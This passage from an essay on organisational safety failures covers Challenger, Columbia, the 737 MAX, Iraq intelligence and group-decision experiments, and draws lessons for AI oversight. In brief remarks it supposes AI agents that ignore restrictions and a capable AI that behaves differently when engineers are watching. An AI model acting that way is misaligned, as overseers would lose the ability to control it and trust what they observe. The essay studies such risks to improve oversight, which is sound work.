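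The designers' error then affected people who had no part in the calculation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, report that fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and overexposed about 665 residents. The military had to urgently evacuate three atolls. The Navy had moved the people of nearby Rongelap away as a precaution in 1946, before two tests at Bikini that were hundreds of times less powerful, but they were at home during the 1954 test.

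Fallout forecasters had to work from the designers' yield estimate, so the designers' mistake about lithium also made the fallout forecast for the islands wrong. Secrecy probably made such mistakes harder to catch. Kunkle and Ristvet trace the secrecy to a 1948 test series and write that it harmed every later operation in the Pacific.

The scientists learned the physics quickly, and lithium-7 became the main ingredient of later American hydrogen bombs. It took longer to change who the tests could put at risk. The fallout had also sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

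### Challenger

Unlike the designers of Castle Bravo, NASA's managers received warnings about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets, built by Morton Thiokol. Two rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint.

The Rogers Commission (1986), in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, traced the problem with the booster joint to 1977, when tests showed that pressure opened the joint slightly instead of closing it. Engineers found the first damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. A year later NASA listed the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed, but kept flying. In 1985 gas burned through a primary O-ring in a related joint.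 NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for each later flight. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life.

On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers objected that the data were inconclusive because O-rings had also been damaged on warm days. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching. The general manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved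 the launch without the engineers' support. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so another executive signed it.

The evidence in the teleconference was weak partly because the participants compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage, which anyone on the call could have done. Damage had occurred on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times.

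NASA's own rules should have stopped the launch. Before each flight, contractors and managers had to certify in a series of reviews that the shuttle was ready, and a constraint on a critical part was supposed to prevent the launch. The reviews failed because managers asked the engineers to prove that a launch would be unsafe, instead of asking Thiokol to prove that it would be safe. They also failed because no one from NASA's safety staff took part in the call and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

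Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote an appendix about how NASA estimated risk. Engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also criticised the claim that an O-ring burned a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. The design called for no burning at all, so any burning meant the engineers did not understand the joint.

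The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two of those flights were lost, or about 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to give a precise rate, but if the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint with a third O-ring, and set up a safety office that reported to the head of the agency.

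### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, seventeen years after the Challenger accident, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its seven crew members. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The design rules allowed no debris to strike the shuttle, but foam had hit it on most flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank had struck a booster, and managers allowed flights to continue while engineers studied the cause.

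Engineers saw the debris strike on Columbia's wing on film the day after launch but could not tell how bad it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three requests for pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have taken. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped the effort after asking around for a formal requirement and finding none. The engineers who wanted the pictures had not made their requests through her channel. They estimated the damage with a computer model calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the wing.

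The shuttle managers believed that foam was too light to break the wing's leading edge. In a test for the board in July 2003, a similar piece of foam made a hole about 40 centimetres across in a sample of the edge. The pictures could have mattered, because the board judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, already being prepared for its next flight, would have been difficult but possible.

The board found that NASA had not retained the lessons of Challenger. Engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, and managers again cited past flights as evidence of safety. Managers were also under pressure to complete part of the space station by February 2004. The safety office set up after 1986 depended on the shuttle programme for much of its money and staff, which made it hard for the office to oppose the programme. The board said that NASA's organisation had contributed as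 much to the accident as the foam had. It recommended a technical authority with its own budget and control over waivers.

NASA set up an independent engineering centre and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit on every flight. When the shuttle flew again in 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank. It missed the shuttle, but NASA grounded the fleet for another year.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

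NASA both ran the programme and checked it. Airliners have an outside regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Outside regulation did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In both 737 MAX crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) established that people inside Boeing had seen the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed that airline pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2015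 an engineer asked by email whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

With Congress's encouragement, the FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who examined their own company's designs. Several of them knew about the ten-second result, but none passed it to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA certification engineers did not know. Boeing also had a financial reason to play the system down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

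The FAA had a second chance to act after the first crash. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on a notice that reminded pilots how to respond.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and made it an offence for their managers to interfere with them.

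An AI developer that tests its own models and reports the results to a government would be in much the same position as Boeing. The FAA had good reason to delegate to Boeing, since Boeing's engineers understood the plane best. The FAA's mistake was to depend on those engineers for the facts it needed to decide what to examine itself.

### Rival explanations

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules. She had begun her research expecting to find that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, when an O-ring came back damaged, the engineers and managers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons. That decision then became the standard for judging the next damaged ring. She called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual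 acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from them.

Vaughan's account explains why intelligent people could watch the damage get worse for years. It does less to explain the night before the launch, when managers overruled engineers who no longer accepted the risk. Groupthink, the pull towards agreement within a close group, does not explain that night any better, because the participants disagreed openly. The Columbia board adopted much of Vaughan's explanation, but she helped write that part of its report, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

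Normalisation also fits the MAX only in part. Boeing's main errors were design assumptions that it did not revisit, and before the first crash in October 2018 it had no series of damaged planes to get used to. The FAA's decision to let the plane keep flying after that crash is closer to what Vaughan described.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, traced some accidents to the technology itself. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. He recommended abandoning a few technologies, including nuclear weapons.

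Perrow was right not to regard Challenger as a normal accident in this sense, because one known part failed in a way that engineers had predicted. The MAX crashes fit his theory better. A single bad sensor set off several conflicting alarms while MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots had only seconds to work out the cause.

Researchers around the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their paper *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) described how carrier crews trained constantly, kept backups for critical jobs and let authority pass to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing. *Collective Mind in Organizations*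 (1993), by Karl Weick and Roberts, added that crews stayed safe by paying close attention to how their work fitted with everyone else's.

This school shows that good organisation can make a great difference, but its researchers chose organisations that were already reliable, so they could not tell whether less reliable ones had the same habits. Carrier crews also repeat the same operation thousands of times and quickly see when they have done it wrong.

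Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear weapons force because it seemed the best case for the high-reliability school. The force had money, discipline and constant training, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Finding serious near misses even there would support Perrow's view.

Sagan found many such incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into the signal to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been flying there so that commanders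 could check on the radar if they lost contact with it. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber together, much as they would in a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that the military often blamed individuals or played down an incident, so it learned less than it could have.

Sagan judged that Perrow's theory did better, and the Thule case supports Perrow's claim that a safety measure can create a new danger. Still, people or equipment caught each of these failures in time. La Porte (1994) objected in *A Strawman Speaks Up* that his group had only described how some organisations kept serious failures rare, and had never claimed that organisations could be free of error. The record fits both views, but it shows that decades without a disaster do not prove that the safeguards had a wide margin.

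The theories lead to different advice for an AI developer. Vaughan's implies that the developer should write down in advance which results must stop work, so that people cannot move the limit after each surprise. Perrow's implies that it should slow the process down or leave out the most dangerous parts. The Berkeley group's implies that it should give junior staff the power to halt an operation and train them to use it. None of these measures would have caught the lithium-7 error, because it produced no warning. Catching it would have required a second team to redo the calculation.

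### How far the cases apply to AI

Inquiries begin with a disaster and work back to its cause, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The Columbia board noted that the shuttle had 4,222 components or functions whose failure could destroy it, and that NASA had waived its normal requirements for 3,233 of them. A manager in 2002 could have found a worrying file on almost any of these, but only investigators working after the accident knew which one to open.

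Researchers also study disasters much more often than uneventful decisions. Managers must have overruled anxious engineers on many projects where nothing went wrong, but hardly anyone has counted these cases. Ignored warnings preceded these accidents, but without that count a reader can't tell how likely an ignored warning is to lead to one.

The best comparison would be with a case where the same organisation decided well, but there are few clear examples. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, citing the risk from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and launched anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the heat shield was damaged. The shuttle landed safely, which does not show that Griffin was right, but the process was clearly better than in 1986 because the dissent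 reached the person who made the decision.

Ord gives an example from March 1939, when Leo Szilard and Teller wanted to keep findings about nuclear chain reactions secret and Fermi wanted to publish them. They voted, and Fermi accepted the majority's decision to keep the findings secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's rival team in Paris, which had not taken part in the vote, published anyway, although Szilard had also asked it to keep quiet.

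The analogy with AI is strongest where the cases concern how people behave in organisations. AI companies also have launch dates, employees who doubt a product's safety, and managers who may ask them to prove it is dangerous. If a company's AI agents sometimes ignore restrictions and the company carries on because no harm has resulted, it is reasoning as NASA did about the O-rings. AI developers also do much of their own safety testing, as Boeing did.

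The comparison with seed AI is weaker where the cases concern technology. NASA flew nearly the same joint 24 times before Challenger, whereas an AI developer may replace its model before a pattern of faults appears. Unlike an O-ring, a capable AI system might behave differently when engineers are watching. Investigators could also study the shuttle and MAX failures, and engineers could repair the faults, but an error in a seed AI might not allow this. Ord adds that the bomb was a weapon built during a total war, while many companies may develop AI without the same kind of arms race.

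AI developers do have the advantage that they can run the same model through thousands of trials before relying on it, and can give outsiders the same model to test, whereas NASA could not launch a thousand shuttles in freezing weather to see how many O-rings failed.

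## Historical cases: errors by governments

Governments have made serious errors both as operators, as NASA did with the space shuttle, and as overseers, as the FAA did with Boeing. Some writers on AI want a government, or a group of governments, to build the most advanced AI in a single project, which would make the state both operator and overseer. The cases in this section come from the United States and the Soviet Union and cover both roles. In one, largely the same US advisers handled the Bay of Pigs invasion badly in 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis well in 1962.

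### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy had inherited the plan and approved it less than three months after taking office.

The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, an essay from the early 1970s, asked how such able advisers had accepted such a weak plan. He defined groupthink as the way people think when the search for agreement in a close-knit group overrides a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. He did not mean that members keep quiet for fear of punishment. They want unity, so they come to believe that whatever the leader or the majority favours is sound. Janis listed eight symptoms:

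- The group feels invulnerable. Kennedy's advisers believed they could hide the American role even after news of the plan leaked.
- Members explain away warnings.
- They take it for granted that the group is moral.
- They hold stereotyped views of opponents. The advisers assumed that Castro's army and air force were feeble, and none of them questioned the CIA's planners about it.
- They put pressure on doubters. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once.
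- Doubters censor themselves. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, objected strongly in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in meetings.
- Members mistake silence for agreement.
- Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome views away from the group. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside it.

As a remedy, Janis advised leaders to withhold their own preferences at first and to ask every member to act as a critic. Separate groups under different leaders should work on the same question, and members should consult trusted colleagues and outside experts. He also recommended a devil's advocate at each meeting, a careful look at a rival's warning signals, discussion in subgroups, and a final meeting for second thoughts. He accepted that these measures take time, which a crisis may not allow, and make leaks more likely.

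Kennedy had already tried several of these measures. In October 1962, after an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, he gathered a group of advisers that became known as ExComm. Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Robert Kennedy and several others had also advised him in 1961, though the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had new heads. This time the president stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. Members questioned matters outside their own departments. Subgroups wrote rival plans for an air strike and a naval blockade, then exchanged papers and criticised them.

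On the first day most of the group, including Kennedy, leaned towards an air strike. Six days later he announced a blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The two decisions are an imperfect natural experiment in procedure because other things also changed between them. In 1961 Kennedy was judging a finished plan from the agency that wanted to carry it out, whereas in 1962 he could compare several plans. The advisers also knew each other much better by 1962. Janis's main principle was that more team spirit brings more danger of groupthink, so on that principle alone the advisers should have done worse the second time.

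Later evidence has weakened Janis's reading of 1961. In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), Roderick Kramer used declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs, and concluded that Janis had overstated the role of group dynamics. In Kramer's view, Kennedy mostly weighed the political damage each option could do. Cancelling the invasion would have left 1,400 angry exiles telling people that Kennedy had lost his nerve.

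The CIA also withheld important information from Kennedy. Its director, Allen Dulles, later wrote in private notes that the agency had expected Kennedy to approve whatever the invasion needed once it was under way. According to a CIA history released in 2005, the agency's planners had concluded in November 1960 that exiles could not seize and hold a beach with an airstrip without the Defense Department's help. The agency apparently never told Kennedy this. A devil's advocate who challenges the arguments presented still cannot produce a memorandum that someone else is withholding. An AI company's safety committee would have the same problem if it saw only the evidence chosen by the team that wanted to launch.

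Bertram Raven kept more of Janis's idea. In *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998), he suggested that the advisers of both Kennedy and Richard Nixon developed a "runaway norm", so that each group kept escalating in the direction it already favoured. Laboratory tests of groupthink have given mixed results.

The success of 1962 may also owe less to procedure than Janis thought. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, found from the tapes that the president resisted military action more steadily than most of his advisers. Kennedy settled the Turkish part of the bargain with a handful of them and hid it from the rest of ExComm. Better discussion also did not correct the group's errors of fact. Cuba held about 40,000 Soviet troops, far more than the Americans thought, and tactical nuclear weapons that nobody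 in ExComm knew about. An invasion could have led to a nuclear battle, however carefully the group had discussed it.

### Iraq's weapons

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the United States invaded in March 2003, its investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) give detailed accounts of the error.

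The agencies had good reasons for their starting assumption. Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors, and in 1991 its nuclear programme had turned out to be more advanced than the agencies had thought. Analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. The WMD Commission found that they ended up demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. Nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have changed their conclusion.

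Almost any finding could then support the assumption. United Nations inspectors had searched for years without finding mobile biological laboratories, and the CIA told a senior policymaker that this showed how well Iraq had hidden them. Analysts and intelligence collectors assumed that Iraqis who denied having weapons were lying or ignorant. The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as red teams, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that nobody used them. The estimate did not go to outside reviewers either. An official involved said they would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody outside held a different view.

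The estimate's claim about mobile biological laboratories rested mostly on one Iraqi émigré, code-named Curveball, who was lying. He provided about 100 reports through a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the CIA question him until 2004. Two other sources provided one report each, and the agencies had already identified a fourth as a fabricator. The estimate nevertheless attributed the claim to multiple sources. The National Security Archive, a research institute, notes that Secretary of State Colin Powell's 2003 speech to the United Nations drew on the same material.

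Analysts often could not tell whether several CIA reports came from the same source or from different ones. Daily briefings for the president repeated the claims, which made a few sources seem like many. Allied intelligence services also exchanged reports without naming their sources, so each could mistake another's copy of the same story for confirmation.

The agencies also more than doubled their satellite imaging of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. Analysts who did not know this thought Iraq had become more active, but much of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures. An AI company that increases its monitoring could likewise mistake a rise in recorded incidents for a rise in actual incidents.

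The analysts also built one uncertain judgement on another without carrying the doubts forward. They thought a certain type of tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons, so its presence at depots suggested to them that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. This in turn suggested that Iraq had recently added to a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes. If a conclusion needs three steps, each with a 70% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, it has a 34% chance of being right.

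The United States' 15 intelligence organisations provided far fewer than 15 independent checks, as a dispute over aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy shows. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, and without that evidence they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which had the nuclear experts, rejected that explanation but accepted the conclusion on other evidence. The estimate's phrase "most agencies believe" hid the fact that neither side found the other's reasons sufficient.

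The CIA had also left the Energy Department's experts out of its tests on the tubes. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove", a CIA analyst told the Senate committee. Rocket specialists at an army intelligence centre did not know the specifications of Iraq's own rocket when they advised that the tubes were too precisely made for rockets.

The dissenting agencies did better. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, and the Air Force was right to doubt that Iraq had built its small drones to spread biological weapons. Each had expertise in its subject, but a process aimed at majority agreement gave that expertise little extra weight.

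The Senate committee blamed groupthink and cited Janis. His theory seems a poor fit, because the agencies were rivals that argued about the tubes for more than a year. Common-cause failure describes the error better, since the agencies shared an assumption and much of the same bad evidence. The same agencies judged Libya's nuclear and chemical programmes correctly, partly because they had better evidence, including from new methods of penetrating the network that supplied its nuclear programme.

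Neither inquiry found any sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but the commission had no authority to investigate how political leaders used the intelligence. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that without such an investigation, nobody could tell whether policymakers should push analysts harder, as the commission recommended, or had already pushed them too hard. When the Senate committee finished its later reports, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, accused the administration of presenting unsupported claims as fact, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. The Senate committee also helped oversee the intelligence agencies, but the Heritage Foundation pointed out that the committee's 2004 report did not consider how well it had done so before the war.

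### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created a conflict of interest in its oversight of nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already produced the country's nuclear weapons, responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it.

The AEC studied the dangers but was slow to publish bad news. A 1957 report for the commission estimated that a very severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When an update in the mid-1960s produced worse figures, the AEC kept the results from the public until 1973. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water did not reach a model reactor core in the way designers had expected. At public hearings that began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own staff and laboratories revealed doubts about emergency cooling that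 the commission had played down.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department. In 1977 Congress abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had championed the technology it oversaw.

The split did not change attitudes at once, because the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. Critics have since complained that the NRC is too cautious, perhaps because a regulator gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear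 power. On balance the split still seems right, because it gave one agency a clear duty to refuse unsafe reactors and left the promotion of nuclear power to others.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Unlike the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the laboratory did not face courts, journalists or public hearings.

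Officials blamed contaminated meat. They confiscated meat and had stray dogs shot, and the KGB took hospital records. The city began giving out antibiotics and vaccine in mid-April, but some people fell ill as late as six weeks after the release. Doctors could probably have saved more patients if they had known at once that people had inhaled the spores.

Secrecy also misled outsiders. The US government accused the Soviet Union of an accident at a weapons facility in 1980, but Soviet officials continued to blame meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first found that explanation plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson's team was able to visit the city. The team's results, published in 1994, showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the base on 2 April 1979. Tissue samples that two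 local pathologists had hidden also confirmed that victims had inhaled the spores.

The cause is still uncertain. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, wrote that one shift removed a clogged filter and the next started the machinery without it, but his account was second-hand. The laboratory belonged to a programme that broke the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, so the government had an unusually strong reason to lie. A lawful AI project would have less to hide, but if it were secret, outsiders would find it just as hard to tell whether its assurances were true.

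### One AI project or several?

The United States currently leaves advanced AI development to competing companies. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that only a government could protect such systems from foreign spies.

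In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, examined the case for merging the Western projects. A single project would give thieves fewer targets, could pool resources and would end racing between Western companies. The effect on China is harder to predict. A larger American lead might make the race less intense, or China might speed up in response. Bureaucracy might also slow a single project down, an advantage to anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

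Hadshar and Davidson thought it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guessed that it would be bad, because it would concentrate too much power, and recommended working to improve whichever arrangement emerges.

The unilateralist's curse is a partial argument for merging projects. A single project removes the danger that the most optimistic developer will act alone, but it also loses the protection of a majority vote among separate developers, unless it arranges for independent judgements internally.

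The Manhattan Project weakens the security argument for a single AI project. It was a single, secret state project, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. One large AI project would have fewer points of entry to guard, but a spy who got in could take everything.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against an American Manhattan Project for AI, because other countries would see a bid for dominance as a threat and might sabotage the project as well as spy on it. An international project could reduce that danger by giving more countries a share.

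Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the option of developing AGI through an international project. Most of the series is work in progress that Forethought's researchers do not plan to continue. *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours such a project and includes a draft treaty in plain English. In a Forethought interview, Hadshar compared projects under the United Nations, a single government, private companies and a coalition of countries. One model for a coalition led by the United States is Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, in which countries' votes depended on their investment.

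The voting rules of an international project could matter enormously. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice without anyone planning it. In that case, a country that joined as a minority shareholder would have very little protection once the majority controlled the system. An international project also does not guarantee more independent judgement, since the partners might all rely on test results from the same American laboratory.

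One intermediate proposal would centralise only pre-training, the costly first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A central project would do this work and be banned from everything else, and competing companies would then adapt and sell the models. It is unclear whether anyone could hold the central project to those limits.

A state programme could also keep rival teams within it. The AEC set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, and the two later reviewed each other's designs. A single AI project could do the same, with a separate agency regulating it, as Congress arranged for nuclear power. The teams would have to run their own tests and see the raw data, since rival intelligence agencies that shared Curveball's reports did not check each other's errors.

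## Experiments on group decisions and on auditors

Researchers can test on a small scale how procedure affects group decisions by giving many groups the same decision and changing one part of the procedure. Historical cases don't allow this, since nobody can rerun the Bay of Pigs meetings with a different chairman to see whether the advisers would have rejected the plan. Most experiments on groups used students working on an invented problem, so they are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size in a company. The best evidence on auditors comes from real factories in India.

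### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose a safety committee of three must decide whether to delay a launch, and there are seven reasons to delay and four to go ahead. All three members know the four reasons to go ahead. They share only one reason to delay, and each knows a different two of the other six. Each member knows four reasons to launch and three to delay, so all three start out in favour of launching. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can find the better choice only by pooling what its members know separately.

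*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports an experiment in which 228 students read about three invented candidates for student president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read about only two of A's good points but all of his bad ones, although the four members together had all eight good points. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different facts.

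Discussion did not correct the bias. In the groups whose facts favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members beforehand to 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus explained this partly by chance, since a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Seven groups with divided information chose A, but each happened to include at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

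Many later experiments had the same result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member knew.

An oversight body could apply this finding by giving every member the full file before anyone forms a view, and by asking each specialist to report what only they know before a vote. The experiments probably overstate how often this would change a decision, because the researchers divided the facts in a way meant to mislead. In a real committee, a fact that only one person knows may be unimportant or wrong. But the students had only 48 short facts to share, while an AI company's test results may run to thousands of pages.

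### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Stasser and Titus had expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start. In some groups they gave two members facts favouring B and two members facts favouring C. Of these groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups in which everyone's facts favoured B. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Later researchers had trouble separating the value of disagreement from the value of having a member who is right. If three people each prefer a different one of three candidates, one of them must prefer the best. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, solved this by giving 135 groups of three a choice of four job candidates, so that all three members could prefer different candidates and all be wrong.

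Groups that started out agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when every member started out favouring a wrong candidate, mainly because they discussed the choice more intensively. They did better still if one member favoured the best candidate. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

Companies often try to get this benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, as Janis recommended. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared appointed advocates with real dissenters in experiments published in 2001. People produced more solutions, and more original ones, when they faced a real dissenter. With a devil's advocate, they tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held. The experiments measured thoughts and proposals, so they do not show that real dissent led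 to better final decisions.

An appointed critic still seems better than none. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal friction. Similar experiments suggest the benefit may shrink when the important facts are harder to uncover.

A safety committee should therefore include someone who really doubts the launch, or a devil's advocate if no such person exists. Members could also write down their views privately before they meet, so that early disagreement does not disappear. Students risk little by disagreeing with strangers for an hour, but an employee may risk a promotion, so a company would have to protect its dissenters as well as invite them.

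Laboratory tests support only part of Janis's theory of groupthink. James Esser's 1998 review of 25 years of research found little support for Janis's central claim that close-knit groups are the most vulnerable, but the leader's behaviour had a more consistent effect. In an early test by Matie Flowers (1977), groups whose leader pushed a solution from the start proposed fewer alternatives and used fewer of the available facts, whether or not the members were close. This is a good reason for the chair of an oversight body to speak last.

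In other groupthink research, people rated past decisions from memory. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues pointed out that these ratings are weak evidence about cause, because people's own theories of what makes a group succeed may bias their answers.

### Sticking with a failing decision

A committee may also have to judge a project that it approved earlier. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive investing a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions to fund, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Each student then learned that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, compared with between $8 million and $9.5 million in the other three conditions. Researchers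 call this escalation of commitment.

The finding is famous but has replicated poorly. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation; participants invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one failed replication and one with mixed results.

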